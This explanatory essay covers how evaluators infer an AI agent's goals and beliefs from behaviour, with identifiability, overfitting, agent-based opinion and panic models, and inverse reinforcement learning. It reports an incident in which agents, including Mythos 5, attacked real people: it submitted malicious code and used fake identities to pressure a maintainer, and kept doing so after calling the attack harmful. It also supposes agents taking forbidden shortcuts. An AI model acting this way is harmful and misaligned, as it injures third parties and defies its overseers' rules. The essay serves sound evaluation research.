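# Inferring an AI System's Goals and Beliefs from Its Behaviour: Identifiability and Overfitting in Many-Parameter Models

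## How goals and beliefs are fitted to behaviour

Inferring an AI system's goals and beliefs from its behaviour means using what the system did to work out what it was pursuing and what it took to be true. Economists do something similar when they infer a shopper's preferences from purchases. In machine learning this is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) stress that all such inference is difficult because there can be several reasons for the same behaviour.

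Inferring a system's goals and beliefs matters to evaluators, the people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities and habits. They often do it informally, by reading a transcript and concluding that the system "wanted" to finish the task or "thought" it was in a test. Some researchers make the inference precise by writing a formula with a few adjustable numbers that stand for goals and beliefs, then searching for the values that best match the record of behaviour. This precision is useful, but it can mislead, because several sets of values may match the record equally well (a problem of identifiability), and a formula with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any record, including its accidental features (overfitting).

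### An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut

Suppose an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and use tools over many steps) has a hard task, and a rule forbids one shortcut because it damages someone else's computer. Over many runs of the same test, the agent takes the shortcut 70% of the time. The evaluator wants to know whether the agent is indifferent to the harm or acts on the belief that no real person is harmed. The answer affects the remedy, because better information about the victim might stop a mistaken agent but would not stop an indifferent one.

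The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this problem in practice in July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, agents with internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5, a model from the company Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute could not yet be certain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

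Reading the agent's reasoning did not settle the matter. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often called its targets simulated, for reasons that do not support that conclusion. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also keep. The investigators then restarted the model from edited summaries of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such edits, the model said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and out of bounds, but its attack rate did not change. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, the same model attempted the final step of such an attack in 60% of samples.

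### The shortcut model

A behavioural model is a formula that turns assumed goals, beliefs and noise into probabilities of observable actions. For the agent with the forbidden shortcut, a simple one is:

P(shortcut) = σ(β(g − w·p·h))

In the expression g − w·p·h, g is the shortcut's gain to the task and h is the size of the harm if there is a real victim. The agent acts as if it believed the victim was real with probability p, and so as if it expected harm p·h. The goal weight w sets how much a unit of expected harm counts against a unit of gain. Obeying the rule has a value of zero in the model, so g − w·p·h is the net advantage of the shortcut over obeying. The harm term is zero if the agent is indifferent to harm (w = 0) or acts as if there were nobody to hurt (p = 0).

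The remaining two symbols turn this advantage into a probability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps zero to one half. Choice sensitivity, β, measures how strongly choices depend on the difference in advantage. At β = 0 the agent is equally likely to choose either option, however large the difference, and at a very high β it almost always chooses the option it rates higher.

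Setting g = 1 and h = 1 amounts to choosing units. If w = 0.72, p = 0.8 and β = 2, the weighted expected harm is 0.72 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.576 and the net advantage is 1 − 0.576 = 0.424. Multiplying by β gives 0.848, and σ(0.848) is 0.70, so the shortcut is predicted in 70% of runs. With β = 10 and the other values unchanged, the rate would be almost 99%.

The form of the equation comes from Boltzmann rationality, a standard assumption that an agent picks each option with a probability proportional to e raised to β times the option's utility. With two options, worth g − w·p·h and zero, this rule reduces to the logistic formula above. Skalse and Abate point out that most behavioural models in their field are some version of "the agent does what is best, with noise", and that human behaviour is far more complicated. The shortcut model also has no term for respecting a rule because it is a rule, so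 an agent that obeys for that reason would appear from the fit to care about victims.

### From a record to parameter values

The evaluator sets g and h, either by designing the test or by making an assumption about it. The evaluator never observes the latent parameters w, p and β directly, but infers them by running the calculation backwards from the system's behaviour.

Suppose the record contains 100 independent runs, 70 with the shortcut and 30 without. If the parameters give a shortcut probability of q, the probability of that exact record is q⁷⁰(1 − q)³⁰. Viewed as a function of the parameters, this number is called the likelihood. Parameters that give q = 0.7 make the record about 3,700 times as probable as parameters that give q = 0.5. Fitting by maximum likelihood means searching for the parameter values that make the likelihood as large as possible. Here the likelihood is largest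 at q = 0.7, but many combinations of parameters give that value. For example, exchanging the two values above, so that w = 0.8 and p = 0.72, leaves q unchanged.

A record with more variety in it helps. If the evaluator reruns the test with harms of different sizes, the model predicts a straight line for the log-odds of the shortcut:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = βg − (βwp)h

The intercept is βg, which gives β once g is set to 1, and the slope then gives the product w·p. With the values used above, the shortcut rate should be 88% at h = 0, 70% at h = 1 and 42% at h = 2. If the observed rates curve away from such a line, the formula itself is suspect, whatever values go into it.

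Researchers now fit closely related formulas to real language models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) assign each case a single latent degree of belief and model the probability of a "yes" decision as an increasing logistic function of that belief. They estimate the function's parameters by maximum likelihood on one set of cases. On a separate set, they infer the belief from some of a model's responses and check whether it predicts the others.

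### Fitted parameters are not the network's weights

A language model's weights are also called parameters, but in a different sense. They are the numbers that training adjusts and that the network uses to compute its output. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, has about twenty billion of them. Anyone can download and read all of them, but none of them is w or p.

The goal weight w is a parameter in the evaluator's formula, not one of the network's weights. If the evaluator changes the formula, say by adding a term for respect for rules, the best-fitting value of w changes even though the network stays the same. A network with fixed weights may also act as if p were high after one prompt and low after another.

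Kułakowski, Gronek and Dydejczyk (2013) complained in *How Many Parameters to Model States of Mind?* that social scientists can rarely fix the parameters of their models, whose values shift between societies and over time. A released network's weights do not shift in that way, but this does not guarantee that w, p and β are stable too.

### Identifiability and overfitting

A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value uniquely. In the shortcut model, β is structurally identifiable once the evaluator varies the size of the harm, because the intercept of the line then determines β. More runs at a single harm size would not identify β, because they would only measure one rate more exactly.

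A parameter is practically identifiable if the data the evaluator actually has confine it to a usefully narrow range. Seven shortcuts in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and anything the evaluator computes from that rate is uncertain as a result. With 700 shortcuts in 1,000 runs, the range shrinks to roughly 67% to 73%.

A parameter is partially identifiable when unlimited data would narrow it to a set of values but not to a single value. Suppose the evaluator knows that β is 2 and that g and h are both 1. A rate of 70% then fixes w·p at about 0.576. Since p is a probability and cannot exceed 1, w must be at least 0.576, but it could be any larger number. If the formula is right, the evaluator has learned that the agent gives some weight to harm, but not how much.

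Overfitting is a different failure, in which a model matches accidents of the observed record and predicts new behaviour less well as a result. For example, if a hundred test scenarios are each run once, a version of the shortcut model with a separate w for every scenario can reproduce all hundred outcomes but cannot predict the outcome of scenario 101. Researchers usually guard against overfitting with held-out prediction, which means testing a fitted model on behaviour they did not use to fit it. Counting parameters is not enough, because even one latent number could encode arbitrary behaviour if the functions linking it to actions were flexible enough, as Smolin and Wilder note.

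A model can pass the held-out test even when its parameters are not identifiable. A shortcut model with the right β and the right product w·p will predict new runs under new harm sizes as well as any version of the formula can, even if its individual values for w and p are quite wrong. An evaluator who checks only predictive accuracy would miss these errors.

### What it means to say that a system has a goal

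Even if the model fits well and its parameters are tightly constrained, whether the agent has the fitted goal and belief depends on what "goal" and "belief" mean, which philosophers dispute. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalist views, which explain belief in terms of the internal representations that carry it, with dispositionalist views, which define belief by its correspondence to behaviour. The same disagreement applies to goals.

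On the mechanistic reading, "the agent gives little weight to harm" means that some state inside the network tracks the harm, or fails to, and helps to produce the choice. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions that the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed for counting an internal representation as a belief. The representation should tend to be true, cohere with the system's other representations, appear across different domains, and be used when the system generates its output.

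Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example of this kind of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid to a goal square, and trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to decode information from the network's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves broadly agreed with it. When one of two equally short paths held a key that opened nothing, the agent picked the key up in 67% of runs. A behavioural model would assign the key a positive goal weight, but the mechanistic reading depends on a further question, which is whether the network represents the key as worth having or has only learned the habit of collecting keys in grid games.

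On this view, a good fit is therefore evidence about a mechanism, and further evidence could overturn it. Arghal and colleagues give two reasons for caution. A system may fail to reach a goal it has because it lacks the ability, and a system with bad internal goals could behave well whenever doing so serves those goals.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), which Smolin and Wilder quote, defines interpretationism roughly as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, the system doesn't need any particular internal structure. Lederman and Mahowald explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that patterns in a system's behaviour as a whole can be enough for it to have beliefs and desires, if interpretationism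 is right.

One worry is that this makes attribution too easy, since one can describe even a thermometer as believing that the room is warm. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's reply that the attribution counts only when it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Attributing goals and beliefs to the shortcut model fails this condition if the evaluator has only one test and one rate, because "it takes the shortcut 70% of the time" predicts the next run exactly as well as any account based on w and p. The attribution starts to meet the condition when the harm or the evidence about the victim changes and the fitted model still predicts the rate correctly. For an interpretationist, having the goal consists in being predictable in this way over a wide enough range of situations.

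The mechanistic reading seems more natural when an evaluator worries about concealment, because a concealed goal has not yet shown in behaviour. Interpretationism suits forecasting, and people can apply it today. Researchers can also want both. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a running log of an AI system's attitudes, ideally including degrees of belief and desire, and a further log of the mechanisms responsible for them. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular internal state, but argue that a precise account of behaviour specifies what anyone searching for the mechanism should look for.

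Mythos 5's behaviour is hard to explain on either reading. Its answers fit a high p, since it said that the maintainer was real and would be harmed, but it kept attacking as if p were low or w were close to zero. An interpretationist has to decide whether a single degree of belief can predict both the answers and the attacks. If none predicts both well, the case for attributing a single belief weakens. Someone who holds the mechanistic view would ask whether the internal state behind the answers also helps produce the attacks.

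## The warning from agent-based models of emotion and belief

The shortcut model has three latent parameters. Social scientists have built models of people's beliefs and emotions with many more, and have argued for years about whether the fitted values mean anything. Much of that argument concerns agent-based models, which are computer simulations of many people who follow rules and respond to one another. The "agents" are these simulated people, not AI systems. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, compare the idea to a flock of starlings, which has no leader and gets its shape from each bird responding to its neighbours. They trace the method in social science to Thomas Schelling's models of segregation in the early 1970s.

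Larooij and Törnberg point out that several different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. An agent-based model can therefore show that certain rules would be enough to produce a pattern, but not that those rules are the real ones.

### Why reproducing an effect proves little

Kułakowski and colleagues start from an old point in sociology, that observing people from outside does not explain their behaviour, because much of it comes from beliefs, emotions and norms that nobody can measure directly. Modellers therefore include these as parameters. Adding parameters lets a model match the data in more detail, which they call a "dangerous temptation". In their view, models with more internal parameters are worse tools for inferring what goes on inside people.

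The reason for this warning is the drift in social parameters mentioned earlier. Fitting works well in physics, where constants do not change. In a social model, a good match may only mean that the modeller found values that happened to suit one case. Besides showing that a model can reproduce an effect, the modeller should therefore run a sensitivity sweep, which means varying the parameters over the ranges that the context justifies (the admissible ranges) to see what happens to the result.

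Testing every combination of parameter values takes a lot of work. With ten parameters and only three trial values for each (small, medium and large), there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations to run and interpret. With five values each, there are almost ten million. Many of these models also involve chance, so each combination needs repeated runs. Modellers can sample the combinations instead of running them all, but Kułakowski and colleagues expect that in practice the analysis of a large model will stay superficial.

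They add a rule of thumb that a model should have fewer parameters than outcomes it calculates, because otherwise the modeller can encode any desired result in the input. Economists have a similar rule. Di Molfetta (2016), in *On parameter identifiability problem in Agent Based economical models*, notes that a standard estimation method needs at least as many summary statistics of the data as parameters to estimate.

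But meeting the rule doesn't guarantee identifiability. If an evaluator measures the shortcut rate at a hundred different harm sizes, the model has a hundred outcomes and only three latent parameters, but w and p still enter only as a product, so more data of the same kind can't separate them. Di Molfetta lists this among four kinds of identification failure.

Kułakowski and colleagues hold their own work to the same standard. In the 1970s the anthropologist Wayne Zachary recorded the friendships among 34 members of a karate club, which then split in two after a quarrel. Equations that Kułakowski had helped to devise reproduced the split exactly. They assume that people dislike being friends with their friends' enemies. Kułakowski and colleagues say that this agreement should be treated as partly luck.

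### Zaller's model and the one-threshold alternative

Their main example of a model with too many parameters is the political scientist John Zaller's account of public opinion, published in 1992. Kułakowski (2008), in *Opinion polarization in the Receipt-Accept-Sample model*, sets out the equations. A person first receives a political message or misses it, and then accepts or rejects it:

P(receive) = 1 − 1/(1 + f + exp(a₀ + a₁ × awareness))

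P(accept, once received) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × awareness + b₂ × predisposition)

The parameter f sets a minimum level of reception, a₀ is the intensity of the message, and a₁ is how much political awareness helps a person notice it. The function σ is the same logistic curve as in the shortcut model. The coefficient b₀ is the message's credibility, b₁ is how awareness affects resistance to persuasion, and b₂ is the effect of the person's existing leanings. Two more coefficients govern how easily people recall an opinion when a pollster asks. Several of these eight parameters can take different values for different messages or periods. The modeller finds them by fitting the curves to polls.

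Kułakowski and colleagues object that this only translates the polls into coefficients that nobody can measure except through the same polls. The model also has an identifiability problem. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance of receiving it times the chance of accepting it, so swapping the two values leaves the result unchanged, as with w and p. Comparing people with different levels of awareness helps separate the two, because more aware people receive more messages but accept a smaller share of them. But this depends on the curves relating awareness to reception and acceptance having the shapes Zaller assumed.

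The objection is probably too harsh. If the coefficients showed regular patterns across many issues, we could learn something from them that we can't learn from any single poll. Malarz, Gronek and Kułakowski (2009), in *Zaller–Deffuant model of mass opinion*, accept this, but say that finding them would take a large statistical investigation and reveal little about mechanisms.

The alternative they favour comes from the bounded-confidence model, which Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues published in 2000. Each agent's opinion is a number. When two agents meet, they ignore each other if their opinions differ by more than a threshold. Otherwise, each moves some fraction of the way towards the other. With a threshold of 0.5 and a fraction of one quarter, agents at 0.2 and 0.6 move to 0.3 and 0.5, while agents at 0.2 and 0.8 stay where they are.

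Kułakowski applied the threshold to Zaller's stream of messages. In his version, each message is a point on a plane whose axes might be "safety vs freedom" and "free trade vs welfare state". A citizen receives a new message only if it lies within a certain distance of one already received. This distance, which he interprets as mental capacity, is the only free parameter. Messages arrive evenly from all sides, so a citizen who received all of them would end up undecided. Citizens with a small capacity start by receiving only messages near their first few. These bring similar messages within range, so their opinions stay lopsided for a long time. The main result is that a smaller capacity leads to more extreme opinions.

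A modeller can try a range of values for one threshold in an afternoon. The model can also be shown to be wrong, which Kułakowski and colleagues count in its favour. It treats differences between opinions as distances, and distances obey the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between A and B is never greater than the distance through a third point C. If real opinions break that rule, the differences between them can't be treated as distances.

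However, the count of one parameter leaves out the model's other assumptions. The original version assumed that citizens listen to the media and never talk to each other, and most agents with a large capacity ended up close to undecided. Malarz and colleagues also let 1,000 agents broadcast their average opinions, with about ten of them speaking for each media message. The cluster of undecided agents then disappeared, although agents with a large capacity still held less extreme opinions than those with a small capacity. Varying the threshold alone would not have revealed how much the result for large capacities depended on citizens not talking to each other.

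### The Amsterdam panic

*Modelling collective decision making in groups and crowds* (Bosse, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2012) simulates the first seconds of a panic in Dam Square, Amsterdam, on 4 May 2010. A man began to shout during the two minutes of silence at the national remembrance of the dead. People panicked and ran, and some were hospitalised with fractures and bruises. In the model, fear, beliefs and intentions spread from person to person. Kułakowski and colleagues had criticised a shorter version of this work from 2011, and the longer article gives enough detail to check their criticism.

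The team tracked 35 people through seven seconds of film and measured the average distance between each person's real and simulated position. They compared four models:

| Model | Average error (metres) |
|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 0.87 |
| Their model without contagion | 0.66 |
| Helbing's model, which treats people as particles pushed by forces | 0.59 |
| Their model with contagion | 0.54 |

Bosse and colleagues conclude that the contagion of mental states is essential for modelling crowds in panic. How well their results support this depends on which parameters they tuned. They tuned 38: a maximum speed for each of the 35 people, the distance at which people influence each other, how far people can see, and the initial strength of one belief. They left most of the psychological parameters at default values chosen by hand. They gave everyone the same value, 0.5, for how openly they express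 fear, how receptive they are to the fear of others, and whether they amplify or absorb it.

So the parameters that describe emotion were mostly assumed, and the ones fitted person by person describe running speed. The model easily passes the counting rule if each of the 1,645 positions it has to match (35 people at 47 time steps) counts as a separate observation. But a person's position at one moment largely predicts their position a tenth of a second later, so there are far fewer independent observations.

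The comparison between the two versions of the model is better evidence than a single good fit would be. Both versions had the same tuned parameters, so the freedom to choose 35 speeds cannot by itself explain why the version with contagion did better. A plausible reason is that people behind fences on one side of the square began to run only after a few seconds, and contagion reproduces this delay because the simulated people become afraid when they see others running. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that this made the scene especially suitable for their model, and that Helbing's might do better elsewhere.

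Even so, the advantage of contagion is known only at the default settings. The team varied parameters one at a time to reduce the error, not to check whether the models would rank the same at other values, and they left the effect of the defaults to future work. They report no test on held-out film. The advantage over Helbing's model was not statistically significant across all time points (p = 0.32), although it was when they added up the errors for each half of the clip. These tests treat the 35 people as independent cases, which fits poorly with a theory in which people influence one another.

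Kułakowski and colleagues accept that panicking people exchange emotions, but ask whether a simpler model would have led to the same conclusion. The 2012 article cites some evidence that it might, from a separate study by Jason Tsai and colleagues. They tested an earlier version of the model, in which only emotion spreads and there are no beliefs or intentions, on film from Amsterdam and from a protest in Greece where police had fired tear gas. It matched or beat two rival models of contagion. Bosse and colleagues leave it to later studies to find out whether adding beliefs and intentions would reduce the error further, which is the most important question for anyone who hopes to infer beliefs from the way a crowd moves.

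### The case for rich models

Researchers still have good reasons to build rich models. Bosse and colleagues wanted a biologically plausible model, so they drew its parts from neuroscience, including research on neurons that respond both when people act and when they watch others act. They wanted to use it to understand how emotions, beliefs and intentions affect one another, as well as to predict movement. A model with a single threshold leaves out most of what they wanted to understand. Critics of simple models have objected for decades that real people are not simple rule-followers, and Kułakowski and colleagues concede that simplicity takes their own models far from reality.

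They also consider a cleverer defence, in which the modeller keeps all the parameters of a large model but holds all except one constant. Formally, the model then has only one parameter, so the others would seem to do no harm. In reply, they borrow Bruce Edmonds and Mario Paolucci's division of a model's use into three steps: encoding facts into it, deriving results from it, and translating the results back to the world. They suggest that the reliability of this whole chain is particularly hard to control in a model with many parameters.

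That is true but vague, and the shortcut model gives a more definite answer. Suppose the agent takes the shortcut in 70% of runs, with g and h both set to 1, and the evaluator fits only the goal weight w:

| Value held for β | Value held for p | Fitted w |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.19 |

Each row fits the record perfectly with one free parameter, yet the agent in the second row gives harm ten times as much weight as the agent in the third. Holding β and p constant hides the uncertainty about them without removing it. The one-parameter fit is fine if there are independent grounds for the constants. Otherwise, the evaluator has to vary them, which means running the sweep after all.

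The same reasoning also counts against small models, a point Kułakowski and colleagues do not discuss. Leaving a process out of a model often amounts to including it with its strength fixed at zero. For example, the threshold model in which citizens never talk is the same as the model with talk when the rate of talking is set to zero. Nobody had justified that zero, and changing it changed the result. A modeller who uses few parameters still needs to justify leaving the others out.

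### Later tests of small and slightly larger models

Even a model as small as the bounded-confidence model is not necessarily safe. In *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025) tested it with parameter recovery, which means generating data from known parameter values and checking whether the fitting method returns them. They replaced the model's sharp threshold with a steep logistic curve so that they could calculate likelihoods. They also gave the method excellent data: everyone's starting opinion, who met whom, and which meetings changed opinions.

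The estimate of the threshold was accurate when the threshold was the only unknown, and its small bias shrank towards zero as the record grew. The estimate of the other parameter, the fraction by which opinions move at each successful meeting, was about 10–15% too high even when the threshold was known. The paper attributes this to the fact that only successful meetings carry information about the fraction, and that a higher fraction makes success more likely by bringing opinions together. When both parameters were unknown, for some true values the likelihood had several local peaks joined by a nearly flat ridge, so with little or noisy data, quite different pairs of values would fit about equally well.

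This is a problem for the view that models with few parameters give reliable parameter estimates, though it is easy to overstate. A parameter estimated with a steady bias of 10–15% can still be identifiable, and a modeller who has measured the bias by simulation may be able to correct for it. Also, the threshold, the parameter Kułakowski kept in his version of Zaller's model, is the one that was estimated accurately. Borile and colleagues worry more about larger models, where several quantities are hidden at once and researchers often have only summary statistics to fit.

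Olukan (2023), in *Heterogeneity in Agent-Based Models*, tested the effect of slightly enlarging a small model of emotion. In her simulation, 1,000 agents can panic spontaneously, catch panic from others, and calm down. She generated data from known rates and then tried to recover those rates from the data. She drew values at random, ran the model, kept the values whose output came closest to the data, and repeated this with a stricter standard each time.

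With one kind of agent, Olukan estimated the contagion rate at 0.19, and the true value was 0.2. She counts this as a success, which is fair for the contagion rate. But her best estimate of the rate of spontaneous panic was 0.016 against a true value of 0.01, and the 95% credible interval covered nearly the whole range she had allowed at the start.

She then divided the agents into two groups, with contagion rates of 0.2 and 0.6, and fitted the model to the total number of panicked agents. The estimated rates were 0.24 and 0.23, yet the model still produced an average total of 699.7 panicked agents, close to the true 700.2. Olukan imagines the same error in a model of vaccine hesitancy spreading among older and younger adults. Officials who relied on the fitted rates would conclude that age made no difference, when hesitancy actually spread three times as readily among the young.

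Olukan attributes the failure to giving different agents different parameters (heterogeneity), but the choice of data seems at least as important. If the two groups are the same size, swapping their rates leaves the total unchanged, so the total cannot show which group panics more easily. Separate counts for each group would show this without removing any parameters. The credible interval for the second group's rate, from 0.09 to 0.80, did contain the true value, so the error was to rely on the best estimate alone. Olukan is cautious about generalizing because she tested only one simple model, with two groups and one calibration method.

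More varied data made parameters identifiable in a model from a very different field. *Multi-objective Bayesian inference in an agent-based model of zebrafish patterns* (the 2026 zebrafish study) simulates how pigment cells form stripes on a fish's skin. Two parameters that govern how one type of cell multiplies were not practically identifiable from any single kind of outcome, such as the final pattern of an ordinary fish. Each outcome ruled out different combinations of values, and together they identified both parameters. Four outcomes were enough, and using eighty made no difference to whether they were identifiable.

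The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to identifiability. The same two parameters can be identifiable or not depending on what the researcher measures, and it helps to measure outcomes that respond to them in different ways. Kułakowski and colleagues were closer to right when they compared parameters with outcomes than when they recommended small models as such. Their advice to sweep the parameters still holds, and a sweep takes less computation when there are fewer of them. A model's flexibility is a separate question from its number of parameters.

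Sweeps have their own limit. In the slides for the 2013 paper, Kułakowski and colleagues suggest that a predictive model may be possible only if the values of the latent variables don't influence the main result. This is sensible advice for prediction, but a result that is the same whatever the latent values are can't be used to infer them. In the shortcut model, larger harms make the shortcut less likely for every positive w, p and β. An evaluator can rely on that prediction without knowing any of the three, but can't tell from its success whether the agent cares a great deal about a victim it half believes in or only a little about one it takes to be real.

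## Why many goals fit the same behaviour

The shortcut model covers a single choice, but AI agents often act over hundreds of steps, and an early step may matter only for what it makes possible later. Inverse reinforcement learning deals with such behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each step an agent can take, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the researcher starts with the behaviour and the environment and looks for a reward function that would explain what the agent did.

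The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped to found the field, wants machines to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he counts everything people have ever done as evidence, including what they have written and filmed. An evaluator uses the same method to infer a machine's preferences from its behaviour.

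The usual setting consists of states, actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. A policy describes the agent's behaviour in every state. The agent multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy yields more discounted reward on average.

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make an observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition. For every action a,

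(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state, P_π contains the transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, P_a contains them when it takes action a instead, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state. The condition means that the agent never gains by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. It is a set of linear inequalities, and in general a region of rewards satisfies them all. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward from this region by a rule of thumb, such as preferring one that makes the observed actions much better than the alternatives.

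### Constant rewards, units and untested alternatives

A constant reward always fits the observed behaviour. An agent that gets the same reward everywhere is indifferent between policies, so every policy is optimal for it, including the one the evaluator observed. More experiments can't rule this out. Amin and Singh point out that no method could be certain of recognising an indifferent agent without misjudging agents that do have goals, because an indifferent agent may act exactly like one with a goal.

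The zero point and scale of the rewards are also arbitrary. If four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an agent with either set of rewards behaves the same way in every environment. This depends on the task never ending, as in Amin and Singh's setting. If the agent could end the task, an extra point per step would give it a reason to keep going.

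Amin and Singh call these two problems representational unidentifiability and regard them as mostly superficial. They use the term experimental unidentifiability for cases where two rewards would produce different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one the evaluator used.

In their example, an agent in a maze takes a shortest path to square x from every starting square. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may be rewarding too, but less so, with the agent passing through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations predict the same moves in this maze. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that y is rewarding. In another maze, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the discount factor is 0.8 and the agent stays wherever it ends up, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%,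 as much as x.

An experimenter with complete control over the environment can remove almost all ambiguity of this kind. Amin and Singh's procedure first pairs the states and lets the agent stay or move to the other state in its pair. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. The experimenter then lets the agent choose between staying in another state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. Those odds locate the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 environments would be enough.

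Real experimenters have less control over the environment. Amin and Singh also simulated 10-by-10 grids in which the experimenter could only build walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best method they tried misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average. They prove that always picking the environment expected to rule out the most candidate rewards takes slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

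This is encouraging for AI evaluators, who can build test environments easily. But the proofs assume an agent that chooses optimally, keeps the same reward in every environment, and knows how each environment works. The last assumption leaves out the question of what the agent believes, which was half the difficulty in interpreting the agent that took the shortcut.

### Potential shaping

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) analyses what behaviour in a single environment can reveal about a reward. It treats a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. If the function returns the same policy for two rewards, no amount of data from that policy can distinguish them. The ambiguity of a reward is the set of rewards that lead to the same policy. Because this set depends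 on the behavioural model, a better inference algorithm can't make it smaller without adding assumptions.

One way to move around within this set is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with zero for states that end the task, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a coding agent can be in one of three states: start, tested and finished. In the start state, it can run tests or submit its code untested. After running the tests, it can submit the code or abandon it. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(start) = 2, Φ(tested) = 10 and Φ(finished) = 0.

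| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Start: run tests | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |
| Start: submit untested code | 5 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |
| Tested: submit code | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Tested: abandon code | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

Under R, testing and then submitting is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and submitting untested code is worth 5. Under R′, testing and then submitting is worth 7 + 0.9 × 0 = 7, and submitting untested code is worth 3. Testing and then abandoning the code drops from 0 to −2. Every plan from the start loses Φ(start) = 2, so the differences between plans are unchanged. This happens for any choice of Φ, because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it.

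The two rewards nevertheless describe very different motives. Under R, the agent values submitting good code and runs tests only as a means to that. Under R′, it values running tests for their own sake, gets nothing from submitting the tested code, and strongly dislikes giving up. An evaluator who sees an agent collect passwords or permissions faces the same difficulty, because behaviour in one environment may not show whether the agent values them for their own sake or for what they make possible.

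### What an agent's mistakes reveal

If an agent always chooses the best plan, its choices reveal little about how much better that plan is than the others. Testing and then submitting is worth 9 to the coding agent, so it would test first whether submitting untested code were worth 8.9, 5 or −1,000. The choices of a noisily rational agent, which follows the Boltzmann rule behind the shortcut model, reveal more because it chooses worse options more often when they are only slightly worse. With β = 0.5, the agent tests first in σ(0.5 × 4) = 88% of runs if submitting untested code is worth 5, but in only 51% if submitting untested code is worth 8.9.

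Skalse and colleagues prove that this extra information removes most of the ambiguity. If the evaluator knows β, a noisily rational policy leaves only two ambiguities in the reward. One is potential shaping, and the other is what they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of a step without changing the average. For example, if half of all submissions pass review, an agent that gets 10 for submitting, whatever the outcome, behaves just like one that gets 20 for passing and nothing for failing. A constant reward can no longer explain purposeful behaviour, because a noisy agent with no preferences would choose every action equally often.

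However, the gain depends on the noise having the assumed form, because the evaluator uses the exact relation between error rates and differences in value to turn percentages into strengths of preference. If β is unknown, the evaluator again cannot determine the units of reward, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves the policy unchanged.

### When the leftover ambiguity is harmless

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the evaluator wants to use the reward for. Skalse and colleagues consider it harmless if every reward in the set leads to the same answer to the evaluator's question. For example, suppose the evaluator knows that the agent is optimal and that, when several actions are tied for best, it takes each of them some of the time. All the rewards compatible with its policy then have the same optimal policies, so the evaluator can use any of these rewards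 to predict what an optimal agent does in that environment. Without the second assumption, a constant reward would also fit, but it makes every action optimal, so it couldn't be used to predict which actions the agent takes.

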